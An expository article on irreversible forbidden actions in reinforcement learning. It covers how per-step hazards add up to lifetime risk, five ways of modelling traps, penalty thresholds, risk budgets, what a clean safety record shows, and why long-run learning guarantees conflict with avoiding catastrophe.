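# Irreversible forbidden actions and the long-run behaviour of reinforcement learning agents

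## Agents, environments and actions that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores well. This works because the agent can recover from most errors, as when a program that loses a game of chess plays another. But some errors are permanent. A robot arm can knock the object it is practising on out of its own reach, and careful driving afterwards cannot undo a fatal crash. Suppose an agent has a tiny probability, at every step, of doing something fatal. If it runs for long enough, will it do so?

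A forbidden action is one that the designer never wants the agent to take, and the ones considered here have effects that nobody can undo. The hazard is the probability that the agent takes the forbidden action at the current step, given the history so far and given that it has not taken the action before. The lifetime risk is the probability that the agent ever takes it. Whether small hazards push the lifetime risk up to 1 depends on whether their sum over an endless run is finite. Theorists model irreversible actions in at least five ways, and a policy can look safe in one kind of model and ruinous in another.

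### Histories, policies and horizons

At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, keep rewards between 0 and 1 and call the record of all past actions, observations and rewards the history. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability for every possible history. The same policy can therefore behave one way for the first hundred steps and quite differently afterwards, and it already contains everything the agent will ever learn, as responses to possible histories. The hazard is the probability that the policy gives to the forbidden action at the present history.

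To compare policies, theorists add up future rewards, usually with weights that shrink over time (discounting). If $\gamma_k$ is the weight on step $k$, the value of a policy at step $t$ is

$$V=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\right),\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps value on the same scale as reward, so a reward of 1 at every step has value 1 regardless of the agent's age. The most common discount is geometric, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

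Discounting gives the agent an effective horizon, which is the number of steps after which the remaining weight falls below some small fraction of the total. With $\gamma=0.99$, 99% of the weight lies in the next 459 steps, and with $\gamma=0.999$ it lies in the next 4,603. Under geometric discounting, the length of this window stays the same throughout the run. The designer worries about risk over the whole run, but an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ maximises an objective that depends mostly on the next few hundred steps. For that agent, a disaster that arrives 1,000 steps after its cause carries a weight of about 0.00004.

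The agent also has to explore, which means taking actions whose effects it does not yet know. The simplest method picks an action uniformly at random with some small probability and otherwise takes the action that looks best. At every step, the agent then has a positive probability of taking any action, including the forbidden one, however bad it looks.

### Mistakes with and without a way back

Most of the theory concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An MDP consists of the states, the actions, the starting state, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

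An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other. The usual measure of this is the diameter, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) defines a communicating MDP as one with a finite diameter. It also gives an equivalent condition: every policy that gives all actions some probability in all states keeps returning to every state. An agent in such an MDP can therefore act at random forever without permanently losing access to any state. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) describes the same assumption as meaning that the agent can always recover after one wrong action.

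Cohen and colleagues call an MDP "ergodic" if every state is reachable under a suitable policy, but the stricter definition requires that the agent keep returning to every state under any policy.

Some irreversible transitions are harmless. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes weakly communicating MDPs, which add to a communicating core some states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Leaving them does no harm because the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. Irreversibility can do harm in multichain MDPs, the general class, where some states may be unreachable from others and the part of the world an agent ends up in can depend on its actions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study this class without resetting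 the agent to its starting state. A trap is a state, or a set of states, with poor prospects from which the agent cannot get back to better ones.

The ban on resets matters as much as the structure of the MDP. In episodic training, the agent returns to the start periodically, typically after a few hundred steps, so an agent that falls into a trap loses only the rest of that episode. In a simulator this does little harm, and the agent can fall in thousands of times and learn from it. Without resets, it can fall in only once. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as cases where fatal mistakes in training are unacceptable and a simulation may miss important details.

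Reset-free learning in robotics is an intermediate case, in which the agent practises without scheduled resets but a person can step in. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, define irreversible states for this setting. They split the states into components whose members can all reach one another. A state is reversible if it is in the same component as the starting states, and irreversible otherwise. The definition depends on what the agent can do by itself, so a state in which an object is on the floor is irreversible if the robot arm cannot retrieve it, even if a person could easily pick it up.

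Once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, until someone intervenes. A person can therefore find the first irreversible state by repeated halving, which means checking about 14 states in a run of 10,000 steps rather than all 10,000. Using this method, Xie and colleagues trained simulated robots on hard object-handling tasks for 3 million steps with about 100 interventions. A forbidden action in the strict sense is one that leads to an irreversible state when nobody is there to intervene.

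### A three-action example

Vanessa Kosoy has a toy environment that is small enough to check by hand. The agent has three actions.

- Action 0 leads to reward 0 for ever, whatever the agent does next.
- Action 1 gives reward 0 on this step and changes nothing.
- Action 2 gives reward 1 on this step and changes nothing.

The best policy is to take action 2 every time. Action 0 is forbidden and leads to an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave under any policy, so the diameter is infinite.

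Action 1 makes the example useful because it gives the same immediate reward as action 0. Action 1 only wastes a step, whereas action 0 is fatal, but their rewards differ only on later steps. An agent that does not know which label goes with which effect faces six possible environments, and its first unaided choice is fatal in two of them. Knowing the effects does not help much if the agent keeps exploring at random. An agent that has worked out that action 2 is best, but still acts uniformly at random on one step in ten, has a hazard of 1 in 30 per step and takes action 0 after thirty steps on average.

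A good formal account of irreversible actions should distinguish action 0 from action 1. It should also sensibly handle an agent that takes action 1 forever, since such an agent is completely safe but useless.

### An absorbing state with low reward

The most common method, already used in the example, is to make the forbidden action lead to an absorbing state with low reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, model an agent's death this way. They study AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that weighs all computable environments. The probabilities AIXI assigns to possible next observations can sum to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They prove that a value-maximising agent behaves exactly as if the shortfall were the probability of entering an absorbing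 state with reward 0. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) restates this equivalence.

Nobody chose the reward of 0 for death because of its effect on behaviour, but the effect is large. If all rewards are zero or more and the agent knows its environment, it avoids certain death whenever something better than 0 is available. If all rewards are negative, the same agent seeks death. Adding a constant to every reward normally does not change which policy is best, but here it can, because the constant is added only to the rewards the agent receives while alive and the reward for death stays at 0.

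An absorbing state deters a reward maximiser only if it is worse than what the agent can get elsewhere, as the three-action example shows. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a trap reward of 0, staying out and taking action 2 has value 1 and taking action 0 has value 0, so the agent stays out. Subtracting 2 from the rewards outside the trap gives action 1 a reward of −2 and action 2 a reward of −1. The best value outside is then −1, the trap still has value 0, and the optimal agent takes action 0 at once. It still does so if the designer adds a penalty that lowers the trap's reward to −0.5. The agent stays out only when the trap's reward is below −1.

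Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in *ROSARL*, using a chain of four states where every step gives a reward of −1. The safe goal is two steps from the start and an unsafe absorbing state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state is penalised no more than an ordinary step, the optimal policy is to enter it, because that ends the penalties sooner. The penalty for entering it has to be worse than −2 to make going to the goal optimal, and it has to be larger when the agent has less control over where its actions lead. But larger penalties also slowed learning in a simulated grid with a lava square.

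Delay raises the price further. A car moving too fast to stop has not yet hit the pedestrian, but the irreversible action is already behind it. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, call the set of states from which failure is still avoidable the viability kernel, and the forbidden action is the one that leaves this set, which can come well before the crash. If the designer can label only the crash, the penalty has to reach back across the gap. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large it must be when the environment is deterministic and the crash follows within $H$ steps. With a reward of $-C$ at every step after the crash, it is enough that

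$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.73 for 100 steps and 151 for 500 steps. For a short-sighted agent with $\gamma=0.9$, $C$ must exceed about 37,600 for a delay of 100 steps. Xie and colleagues avoid this growth by labelling the irreversible states as well as the visible accident, so a reward slightly below the ordinary minimum is enough.

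Penalty thresholds do not let the designer set how much risk the agent accepts. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the designer's limit on risk allows the agent to take a fatal but rewarding action with probability 0.1. With a penalty below 10 the optimal agent always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10 every probability from 0 to 1 scores the same, so no penalty makes 0.1 the uniquely optimal probability. The thresholds also concern only the optimal policy, which an agent can follow only if it knows where the trap is. Thomas and colleagues point out that methods that learn without a model of the environment typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them.

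### An event in the history

Cohen and colleagues take a more abstract approach, based on events. They do not want to assume that the world has a manageable set of states, so they have no particular state to label as death. An event is any set of infinite histories (subject to a technical condition that allows probabilities to apply), and it happens if the actual history belongs to the set. In the three-action example, the event would be "action 0 occurs at least once".

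The term "destroyed" is deliberately left without a fixed definition. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that nothing the agent does affects what it observes any more, but either choice invites objections. If an agent arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops receiving anything, some philosophers would deny that it has been destroyed. The fallback is an argument that a formal definition must exist even if nobody can write it out. A person's brain can be described as a probability distribution over answers, and "destroyed" can then be defined by the set of histories at which this person would say, with probability above 0.9, that the agent seems destroyed.

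This generality is the strength of the approach. Their theorem is that, for any given event, agents with a certain long-run guarantee either bring it about or lose the power to. It applies to destruction because it applies to every event. The drawback is that the formalism has no measure of harm. It treats "the agent is destroyed" and "the agent prints the letter q" alike, and marks neither as forbidden. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid an event unless the rewards happen to supply one.

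### A chance of survival at each step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the lifetime risk of catastrophe into the agent's objective. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given the situation, the action and no earlier catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which by the chain rule of probability is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The steps need not be independent, because each payoff is conditional on there having been no catastrophe so far.

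If the payoff at each step is the chance of surviving that step, the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs, which can be low even when their average is high. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of surviving them all. To survive with probability 0.99, it needs a payoff of about 0.99999 at every step. Plaut and colleagues therefore measure success by the agent's total shortfall against a trusted policy, the mentor, and require that total to go to zero as the run gets longer. In most learning theory, only the average shortfall per step has to go to zero, which allows a fatal error.

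The payoff is conditional on the action, so it is not quite one minus the hazard. In the three-action example, action 0 has payoff 0 and the other two have payoff 1, while the hazard is the probability that the policy gives to action 0. The model allows actions that are only somewhat dangerous, which a simple list of forbidden actions cannot express. The agent never observes the payoffs, which is realistic because people see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was.

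The product measures only survival. Actions 1 and 2 both score 1, so an agent that idles forever is optimal. For that reason, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues treat this model as an intermediate step, and then also prove a guarantee about reward.

### A loss that does not shrink

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to the length of the run. Regret is the reward that a reference policy would have earned minus the reward that the agent earned. Over a run of $T$ steps, the agent loses a reward of 1 if it takes action 1 once, and a reward of $T$ if it takes action 0 on the first step.

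The discounted version uses the value of each action in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, that is, as the horizon grows without limit. Suppose the agent takes one action now and behaves optimally afterwards. Action 2 has value 1, action 1 has value $\gamma$, and action 0 has value 0. Compared with action 2, action 1 loses 0.01 when $\gamma=0.99$, 0.001 when $\gamma=0.999$, and nothing in the limit, while the loss from action 0 is always 1. Kosoy's safe actions are those with the highest value in the limit, which separates action 0 from action 1 without anyone having to label a state as death.

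This is probably the most useful of the five formalisations for comparing mistakes of different sizes. A region where the agent can never again earn more than 0.5 per step counts as a trap, with a loss of 0.5, even if the agent can move freely inside it. But the limit can mislead at any particular horizon. A state that gives no reward for 1,000 steps and then releases the agent is not a trap, because the loss it causes vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but for an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ it is practically as bad as death.

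A deeper limitation is that the definition depends only on reward. An agent that permanently harms something the reward function does not measure, but still earns 1 per step, has not entered a trap. And because the loss is never more than 1, the risk of ruin can be weighed against ordinary losses. At $\gamma=0.999$, a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in the trap has the same expected loss as one idle step. As the horizon lengthens, the expected loss from the gamble stays the same while the loss from an idle step shrinks, which makes it possible for a designer to tune policies to be more cautious the longer they have to run.

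### An unboundedly negative reward

The obvious reply is to make the loss infinite, or at least unbounded. This fits the idea behind "forbidden", that no amount of ordinary success can make up for the action. If the penalty is finite, the gamble becomes worthwhile once the probability of incurring it is small enough. For example, a penalty of a million with a probability of one in a billion is an expected loss of 0.001.

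An infinite penalty for catastrophe leaves an agent unable to compare risky actions. If one action has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe and another has an even chance, both have an expected value of minus infinity. If every action carries some risk, they all tie. If there is a mentor whose choices carry no such risk, the agent should ask for help at every step, however much reward it loses by asking. An infinite penalty also makes learning harder. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* assumes bounded rewards because an agent can easily miss a single arbitrarily large one, and the same is true of a single arbitrarily large loss.

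An infinite penalty is also unnecessary in the deterministic settings that Massiani and colleagues study. They prove that if failure follows within a bounded time of leaving the viability kernel, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and any larger penalty gives the same behaviour. In stochastic settings, a designer who wants the ban to override any reward can remove it from the reward function and rank policies first by lifetime risk, then by reward. Unlike an infinite penalty, this ranking distinguishes a lifetime risk of one in a billion from a risk of one half. It also places an agent that takes action 1 for ever above one that does useful work at a lifetime risk of one in a trillion.

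## When a small probability per step adds up to a certainty

Lifetime risk is easiest to work out when the hazards do not depend on what happens during the run. Let $p_t$ be the hazard at step $t$, and suppose the whole sequence is fixed in advance. As in the survival model of Plaut and colleagues, the chance of getting through a run is the product of the chances of getting through each step:

$$\text{survival after } T \text{ steps}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t),\qquad \text{lifetime risk}=1-\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t).$$

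"Survival" here means only that the agent has not yet taken the forbidden action.

### The sum test

The lifetime risk is 1 exactly when the hazards sum to infinity or one of them equals 1. The proof is short. A hazard of 1 makes one factor 0, and then the whole product is 0. If the hazards sum to infinity, the inequality $1-x\le e^{-x}$, which Harvard's *Unit 9* lecture notes on probability also use, gives

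$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)\le e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_T)},$$

and the right-hand side goes to 0 as $T$ grows.

If the sum is finite and every hazard is below 1, the lifetime risk is also below 1. Because the sum is finite, there is a step $N$ after which the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so an agent that gets past step $N$ without taking the action has a better than even chance of never taking it. The agent also has a positive chance of getting that far, because that chance is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

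The same two inequalities hold for finite runs. If the hazards so far add up to $s$, the risk so far lies between $1-e^{-s}$ and $s$. The risk is about 1% when $s$ is 0.01 and at least 95% when $s$ reaches 3. *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem* (2020) derives bounds of this kind from how fast the sum grows.

A risk of 1 means that the action is certain in the sense used in probability theory. An endless run without the action is still conceivable, like a coin landing heads forever, but it has probability 0.

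### Three sequences of hazards

If an agent has a constant one-in-a-million chance of taking a forbidden action at each step, the probability that it avoids one for $T$ steps is $(1-10^{-6})^T$, or very nearly $e^{-T/1{,}000{,}000}$. The probability that it has taken one reaches 50% after about 693,000 steps, 63% after a million and 99% after 4.6 million. An agent that acts ten times a second reaches 50% in about 19 hours.

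Now let the hazard fall as the agent gets older, with $p_t=1/(t+1)$. The product telescopes:

$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{T}{T+1}=\frac{1}{T+1}.$$

The probability that the agent is still waiting after $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$. This goes to 0, so the agent is certain to take the action eventually. But the expected waiting time is infinite, because it is the sum of these probabilities over $n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, which is $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$ and diverges. Half of the agents take the action on their first step, while about one in a million gets through a million steps, and these rare agents wait long enough to make the average infinite.

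With $p_t=1/(t+1)^2$, each factor equals $t(t+2)/(t+1)^2$ and the product telescopes again, to

$$\frac{T+2}{2(T+1)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac12 .$$

The agent has a 50% chance of never taking the action, even though the hazard is positive at every step. Nearly all of the risk falls in the first ten steps. The probability of surviving them is 54.5%, and an agent that does so has a 92% chance of never taking the action.

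### Hazards that depend on the history

A learning agent's hazards depend on what it has seen. The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas are the standard tools for long sequences of events. If the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen, whether or not the events are independent. If the probabilities sum to infinity and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen.

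The second lemma can fail without independence. Lecture notes from Durham University give a counterexample in which a single number $X$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the $n$th event is that $X<1/n$. The probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which sum to infinity, but whatever value $X$ takes, the events stop happening once $1/n$ drops below $X$.

Neither lemma is much use for an irreversible action when applied to the events "the agent takes the action at step $t$". At most one of these events can happen, so their probabilities never sum to more than 1. With a hazard of $1/(t+1)$, for example, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which sum to exactly 1. Because the sum is always finite, the second lemma never applies, and the first shows only the trivial fact that the action does not happen infinitely often.

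Paul Lévy's conditional form of the Borel-Cantelli lemma replaces each event's probability with its probability given the history so far. The events need not be independent. With probability 1, infinitely many of them happen if and only if these conditional probabilities sum to infinity. *The second Borel-Cantelli lemma*, a file in the computer-checked mathematics library Mathlib, derives the independent case from Lévy's version.

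If an action can happen only once, its conditional probability drops to 0 once the agent has taken it. Since the action cannot happen infinitely often, Lévy's result implies that the conditional probabilities have a finite sum in almost every run. Therefore, in almost every run where the agent never takes the action, its hazards have a finite sum. If the hazards sum to infinity along every infinite history without the action, the lifetime risk is 1.

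A finite sum of the per-step probabilities along the actual history does not show that the agent avoided the action, because the sum ends when the agent takes it. If the agent takes the action on step 3, the sum has only three terms. The lemma also does not give the lifetime risk when some histories are safer than others.

To get that number, compare the agent with a modified copy that cannot take the forbidden action. The copy follows the same policy but scales up the probabilities of the other actions to fill the gap. Any history without the forbidden action has the copy's probability multiplied by the factors $1-p_t$ along the way. Averaging over the copy's histories gives

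$$\text{lifetime risk}=1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{copy}}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t)\right].$$

Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of seeing a warning before it first acts. If it sees the warning, its hazard is 0 forever; otherwise, its hazard stays at one in a thousand. The product is 1 on histories with a warning and 0 on the others, so the lifetime risk is 70%.

For an outside observer who knows only that the agent has not taken the action yet, the hazard is an average over all the histories still possible. F. Thomas Bruss's counterpart to the Borel–Cantelli lemma covers this case. Biró and Curbelo (2020), in *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, adapt its proof to show that the action is certain exactly when the averaged hazards sum to infinity. In the warning example, the averaged hazard starts at 0.0007 and falls towards 0, because a growing share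 of the agents still running saw the warning. Its sum is finite, consistent with a lifetime risk of 70%.

In practice nobody knows the hazards exactly, but lower bounds on them can be enough. *Recurrence and transience of Rademacher series* (2022) includes a conditional lemma that requires only lower bounds whose sum is infinite. The bounds may fail on some histories, as long as the probabilities of these exceptions have a finite sum. The proof bounds the chance that none of the events has happened yet, so the argument also applies to an action that can happen only once.

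### Chance and credence

In the warning example, the 30% is a physical chance. If the agent is run many times, about 30% of the runs will include a warning. But a designer who puts the probability of a dangerous fault at 30% is usually expressing a credence, or degree of belief, because the fault is either there or not. The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argue that safety engineers should keep a failure rate separate from their confidence in it, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) they criticise standards that blur the two.

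Suppose a designer thinks an agent's hazard is either 0 or one in a thousand at every step, with equal credence. The lifetime risk is one half, because the agent never takes the forbidden action if the hazard is 0 and is certain to take it eventually if the hazard is one in a thousand. Each clean step is evidence for the harmless hypothesis, so the designer's credence in it should rise from 50% to 73% after 1,000 clean steps and to over 99% after 5,000. Averaging the two hazards to 1 in 2,000 and treating that as constant ignores this evidence, and the sum test then wrongly gives a lifetime risk of 1.

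The distinction matters even more when there are many copies of the agent. If 1,000 copies share one policy, and there is a 50% chance that the policy has a hazard of 0, then there is a 50% chance that none of them ever takes the action. If each copy instead has its own independent 50% chance of being harmless, the probability that all 1,000 are harmless is $2^{-1000}$.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use the credence that a system's hazard is exactly 0 as a lower bound on the probability that it survives a run of any length. They consider a system that will face 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime. An engineer who wants 90% confidence that it will never fail could show that the chance of failure per demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Alternatively, the engineer could argue for a 90% credence that the system has no dangerous fault,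 and the 90% confidence would then hold even over a billion demands.

A reinforcement learning agent can have a hazard of exactly 0, since a designer can remove the forbidden action from its options or prove that its policy never selects it. The credence that the hazard is 0 then depends on whether the block works or the proof describes the real system. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that nobody can be completely certain of this. They also doubt that regulators would be satisfied with the credence alone, since almost nobody would accept a 10% chance that an aircraft has a fault that crashes 1% of its flights.

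### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has run for $n$ steps without taking the forbidden action. If its hazard, the probability of taking the action at each step, is a constant $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ is above roughly $3/n$. So $3/n$ is an approximate upper 95% confidence limit on the hazard. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this calculation, called the rule of three, to surgeons who report no complications in more than about 30 patients.

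If an agent runs for a million steps without taking a forbidden action, we can be 95% confident that the probability of one is at most three in a million per step. At that upper limit, the agent would still have a 95% chance of taking a forbidden action in the next million steps. Showing with the same confidence that the risk over a coming run is below 1% requires a record without forbidden actions about 300 times as long as that run.

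A confidence limit rules out hazards that fit the record badly, but it does not give the probability of surviving the next stretch. For that one needs a prior, a distribution of credence over the possible hazards before the run begins. With a uniform prior on a constant hazard, the probability of surviving $m$ more steps after $T$ clean ones is

$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{T+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{T}\,dp}=\frac{T+1}{T+m+1}.$$

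When $m=T$ this is barely above one half, so a clean record has about an even chance of lasting as long again. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same even odds in continuous time, starting from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. An observer with that prior must see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, before giving even odds to a billion more.

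The uniform prior is common in safety work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses it to estimate failure probabilities from test-track trials, and after 1,000 trials without a failure it would give an estimate of 1 in 1,002. After $T$ clean steps, the estimate for the next step is $1/(T+2)$. Step $t$ follows $t-1$ clean steps, so its estimate is $1/(t+1)$, the same as the hazard worked through above. An unknown constant hazard with a uniform prior therefore gives the same distribution of waiting times as a known hazard that falls like $1/(t+1)$, and the lifetime risk is 1 in both cases. The uniform prior assigns zero probability to a hazard of exactly 0, and that probability stays at zero after any number of clean steps.

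These even odds depend heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans clearer. The old agent's known risk of a serious reaction was 0.15%, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, they get an upper limit of 0.11%. By the same calculation as above, their prior gives about a 97% chance that the next 167 patients also have no reaction, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. They point out that the uniform prior puts half its weight on risks above 50%, which no one would believe of a drug.

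Strigini and Povyakalo require only a credence that the hazard is exactly 0, not a full prior. They then find the distribution of the remaining credence that gives the lowest probability of survival. A large hazard would probably have caused a failure already, and a tiny one would barely lower the probability of survival, so the worst case lies in between. With a 50% credence that the hazard is 0, the probability of surviving as long again is at least 83%. With a 90% credence, it is at least 97%. As the forecast reaches further ahead, these worst-case figures fall towards 50% and 90%.

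*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to more detailed prior beliefs and to records that contain failures. After a single failure, the hazard can no longer be 0, so the worst-case probability of survival goes to 0 as the future period gets longer. Even if an irreversible action ends the agent's operation, the result still applies to other copies with the same policy.

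These calculations all treat steps as independent trials with a constant hazard. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the independence assumption. A very long clean record may then mean only that each trial repeated the last, as when an agent spends a million steps in the same few safe situations. If the system might have a hazard of exactly 0, more clean trials still cannot lower confidence that its hazard is below a given bound, but that confidence levels off short of certainty.

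The assumption of a constant hazard is harder to defend for a learning agent. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* warns that operating hours count as evidence only if the software stays exactly the same and the operating conditions match those of the intended use. An agent that updates its policy as it learns breaks the first condition by design. A clean record from last month's policy is evidence about this month's only if there is reason to think the update did not raise the hazard.

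### A risk budget for an endless run

The sum test also shows how to make an endless run acceptably safe. Choose a total risk budget $\delta$ and divide it among the steps so that the hazards never add up to more than $\delta$. One way is to make them proportional to $1/t^2$. Since $1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots=\pi^2/6$, the schedule

$$p_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

adds up to exactly $\delta$, and the lifetime risk is at most $\delta$. Hazards that depend on the history are no obstacle, as long as their sum stays within $\delta$ along every history.

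With a budget of 1%, this schedule allows a hazard of 0.6% on the first step, about 6 in a billion on step 1,000 and about 6 in a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) on step one million. It spends 61% of the budget at once, which seems a poor bargain for an agent that knows least at the start. A designer can spread the spending out with

$$p_t=\frac{\delta\,k}{(t+k-1)(t+k)},$$

which also adds up to $\delta$ but takes $k$ steps to spend the first half. With $k$ equal to a million and the same 1% budget, the first hazard is only about one in 100 million.

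The hazards can fall more slowly than $1/t^2$ and still have a finite sum, but not as slowly as $1/t$. Even a hazard as small as $0.001/t$ has an infinite sum. This is a problem when an agent has to keep exploring to learn, because some exploration schedules require the probabilities of each action to have an infinite sum over time.

### Floors and finite runs

A risk budget works only if the hazard can keep falling. If the hazard never drops below some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability of surviving $T$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, which goes to 0 as $T$ grows, however small $\varepsilon$ is. This lower limit may come from outside the policy. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* gives the example of cosmic rays that flip bits in a computer's memory. If a hardware fault can make the machine take the forbidden action, the hazard of the whole system is above 0 even when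 the policy gives that action a probability of exactly 0. Redundant hardware reduces the lower limit but doesn't remove it. To keep the lifetime risk below 1, engineers would have to keep improving the hardware forever, fast enough that the fault probabilities also had a finite sum.

Suppose, for illustration, that hardware faults cause the forbidden action with probability $10^{-15}$ per step. Under the 1% budget with hazards proportional to $1/t^2$, the policy's own hazard drops below this rate after about 2.5 million steps. From then on, hardware faults are the larger danger, and over an endless run they make the action certain. But they take $10^{13}$ steps to add 1% to the risk, which is more than 30,000 years at ten steps a second.

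Long finite runs and infinite ones can call for opposite judgements about an agent's safety. Whether the hazards sum to infinity depends only on their long-run behaviour, so changing the first billion makes no difference to it, although setting any of them to 1 would make the forbidden action certain. The risk over a run of a billion steps, however, depends only on those first billion hazards. With a hazard of $0.001/(t+1)$, the agent is certain to take the action eventually, but the risk does not reach 50% until about $10^{301}$ steps. An agent with a hazard of one half on its first step and 0 afterwards passes the sum test, but it should not be run because it has a 50% chance of taking the action immediately.

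What counts as a long run also depends on the number of copies. A million copies of the agent with the illustrative hardware floor would together accumulate those 30,000 years of running time in about twelve days. Aviation engineers already add up operating time across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and they consider the requirement reasonable. Over an endless series of such fleets, the same rate makes a failure certain.

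Engineers who assess self-driving cars also limit their claims to a finite future. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method in which a manufacturer deploys vehicles in stages and, at each stage, claims safe operation only over a limited "confidence horizon". Evidence from the early stages then supports stronger claims later. Short horizons help because, with a uniform prior, an agent that has a clean record of $T$ steps has a 99% chance of surviving another $T/100$ steps. But if each stage extends the record by 1%, the record doubles after about 70 stages, and the chance of surviving all of them falls to one half.

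## What long-run learning guarantees require an agent to try

A risk budget keeps an endless run acceptably safe by keeping the sum of the hazards finite. Most proofs that a reinforcement learning agent will eventually behave well instead require the agent to keep trying every action, with probabilities that sum to infinity, so that no wrong belief about an action can last forever. The agent cannot meet both requirements if one of the actions is forbidden and irreversible. Under some of these guarantees, the loss of an agent already in a trap counts in full, while under others the agent counts as a success.

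### Trying every action infinitely often

Q-learning is one of the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms. The agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each state $s$ and action $a$. The number is its estimate of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts optimally from then on. Each time it takes $a$ in $s$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a state $s'$, it moves the estimate towards what it has just seen:

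$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\right).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. In a finite MDP, the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.

The condition is needed to remove the influence of the agent's initial guess. After $n$ updates, that guess has a weight of $(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots(1-\alpha_n)$ in the estimate. This product has the same form as a survival probability, so the sum test applies to it. If every rate is below 1, the weight goes to 0 only if the rates sum to infinity, which requires infinitely many tries.

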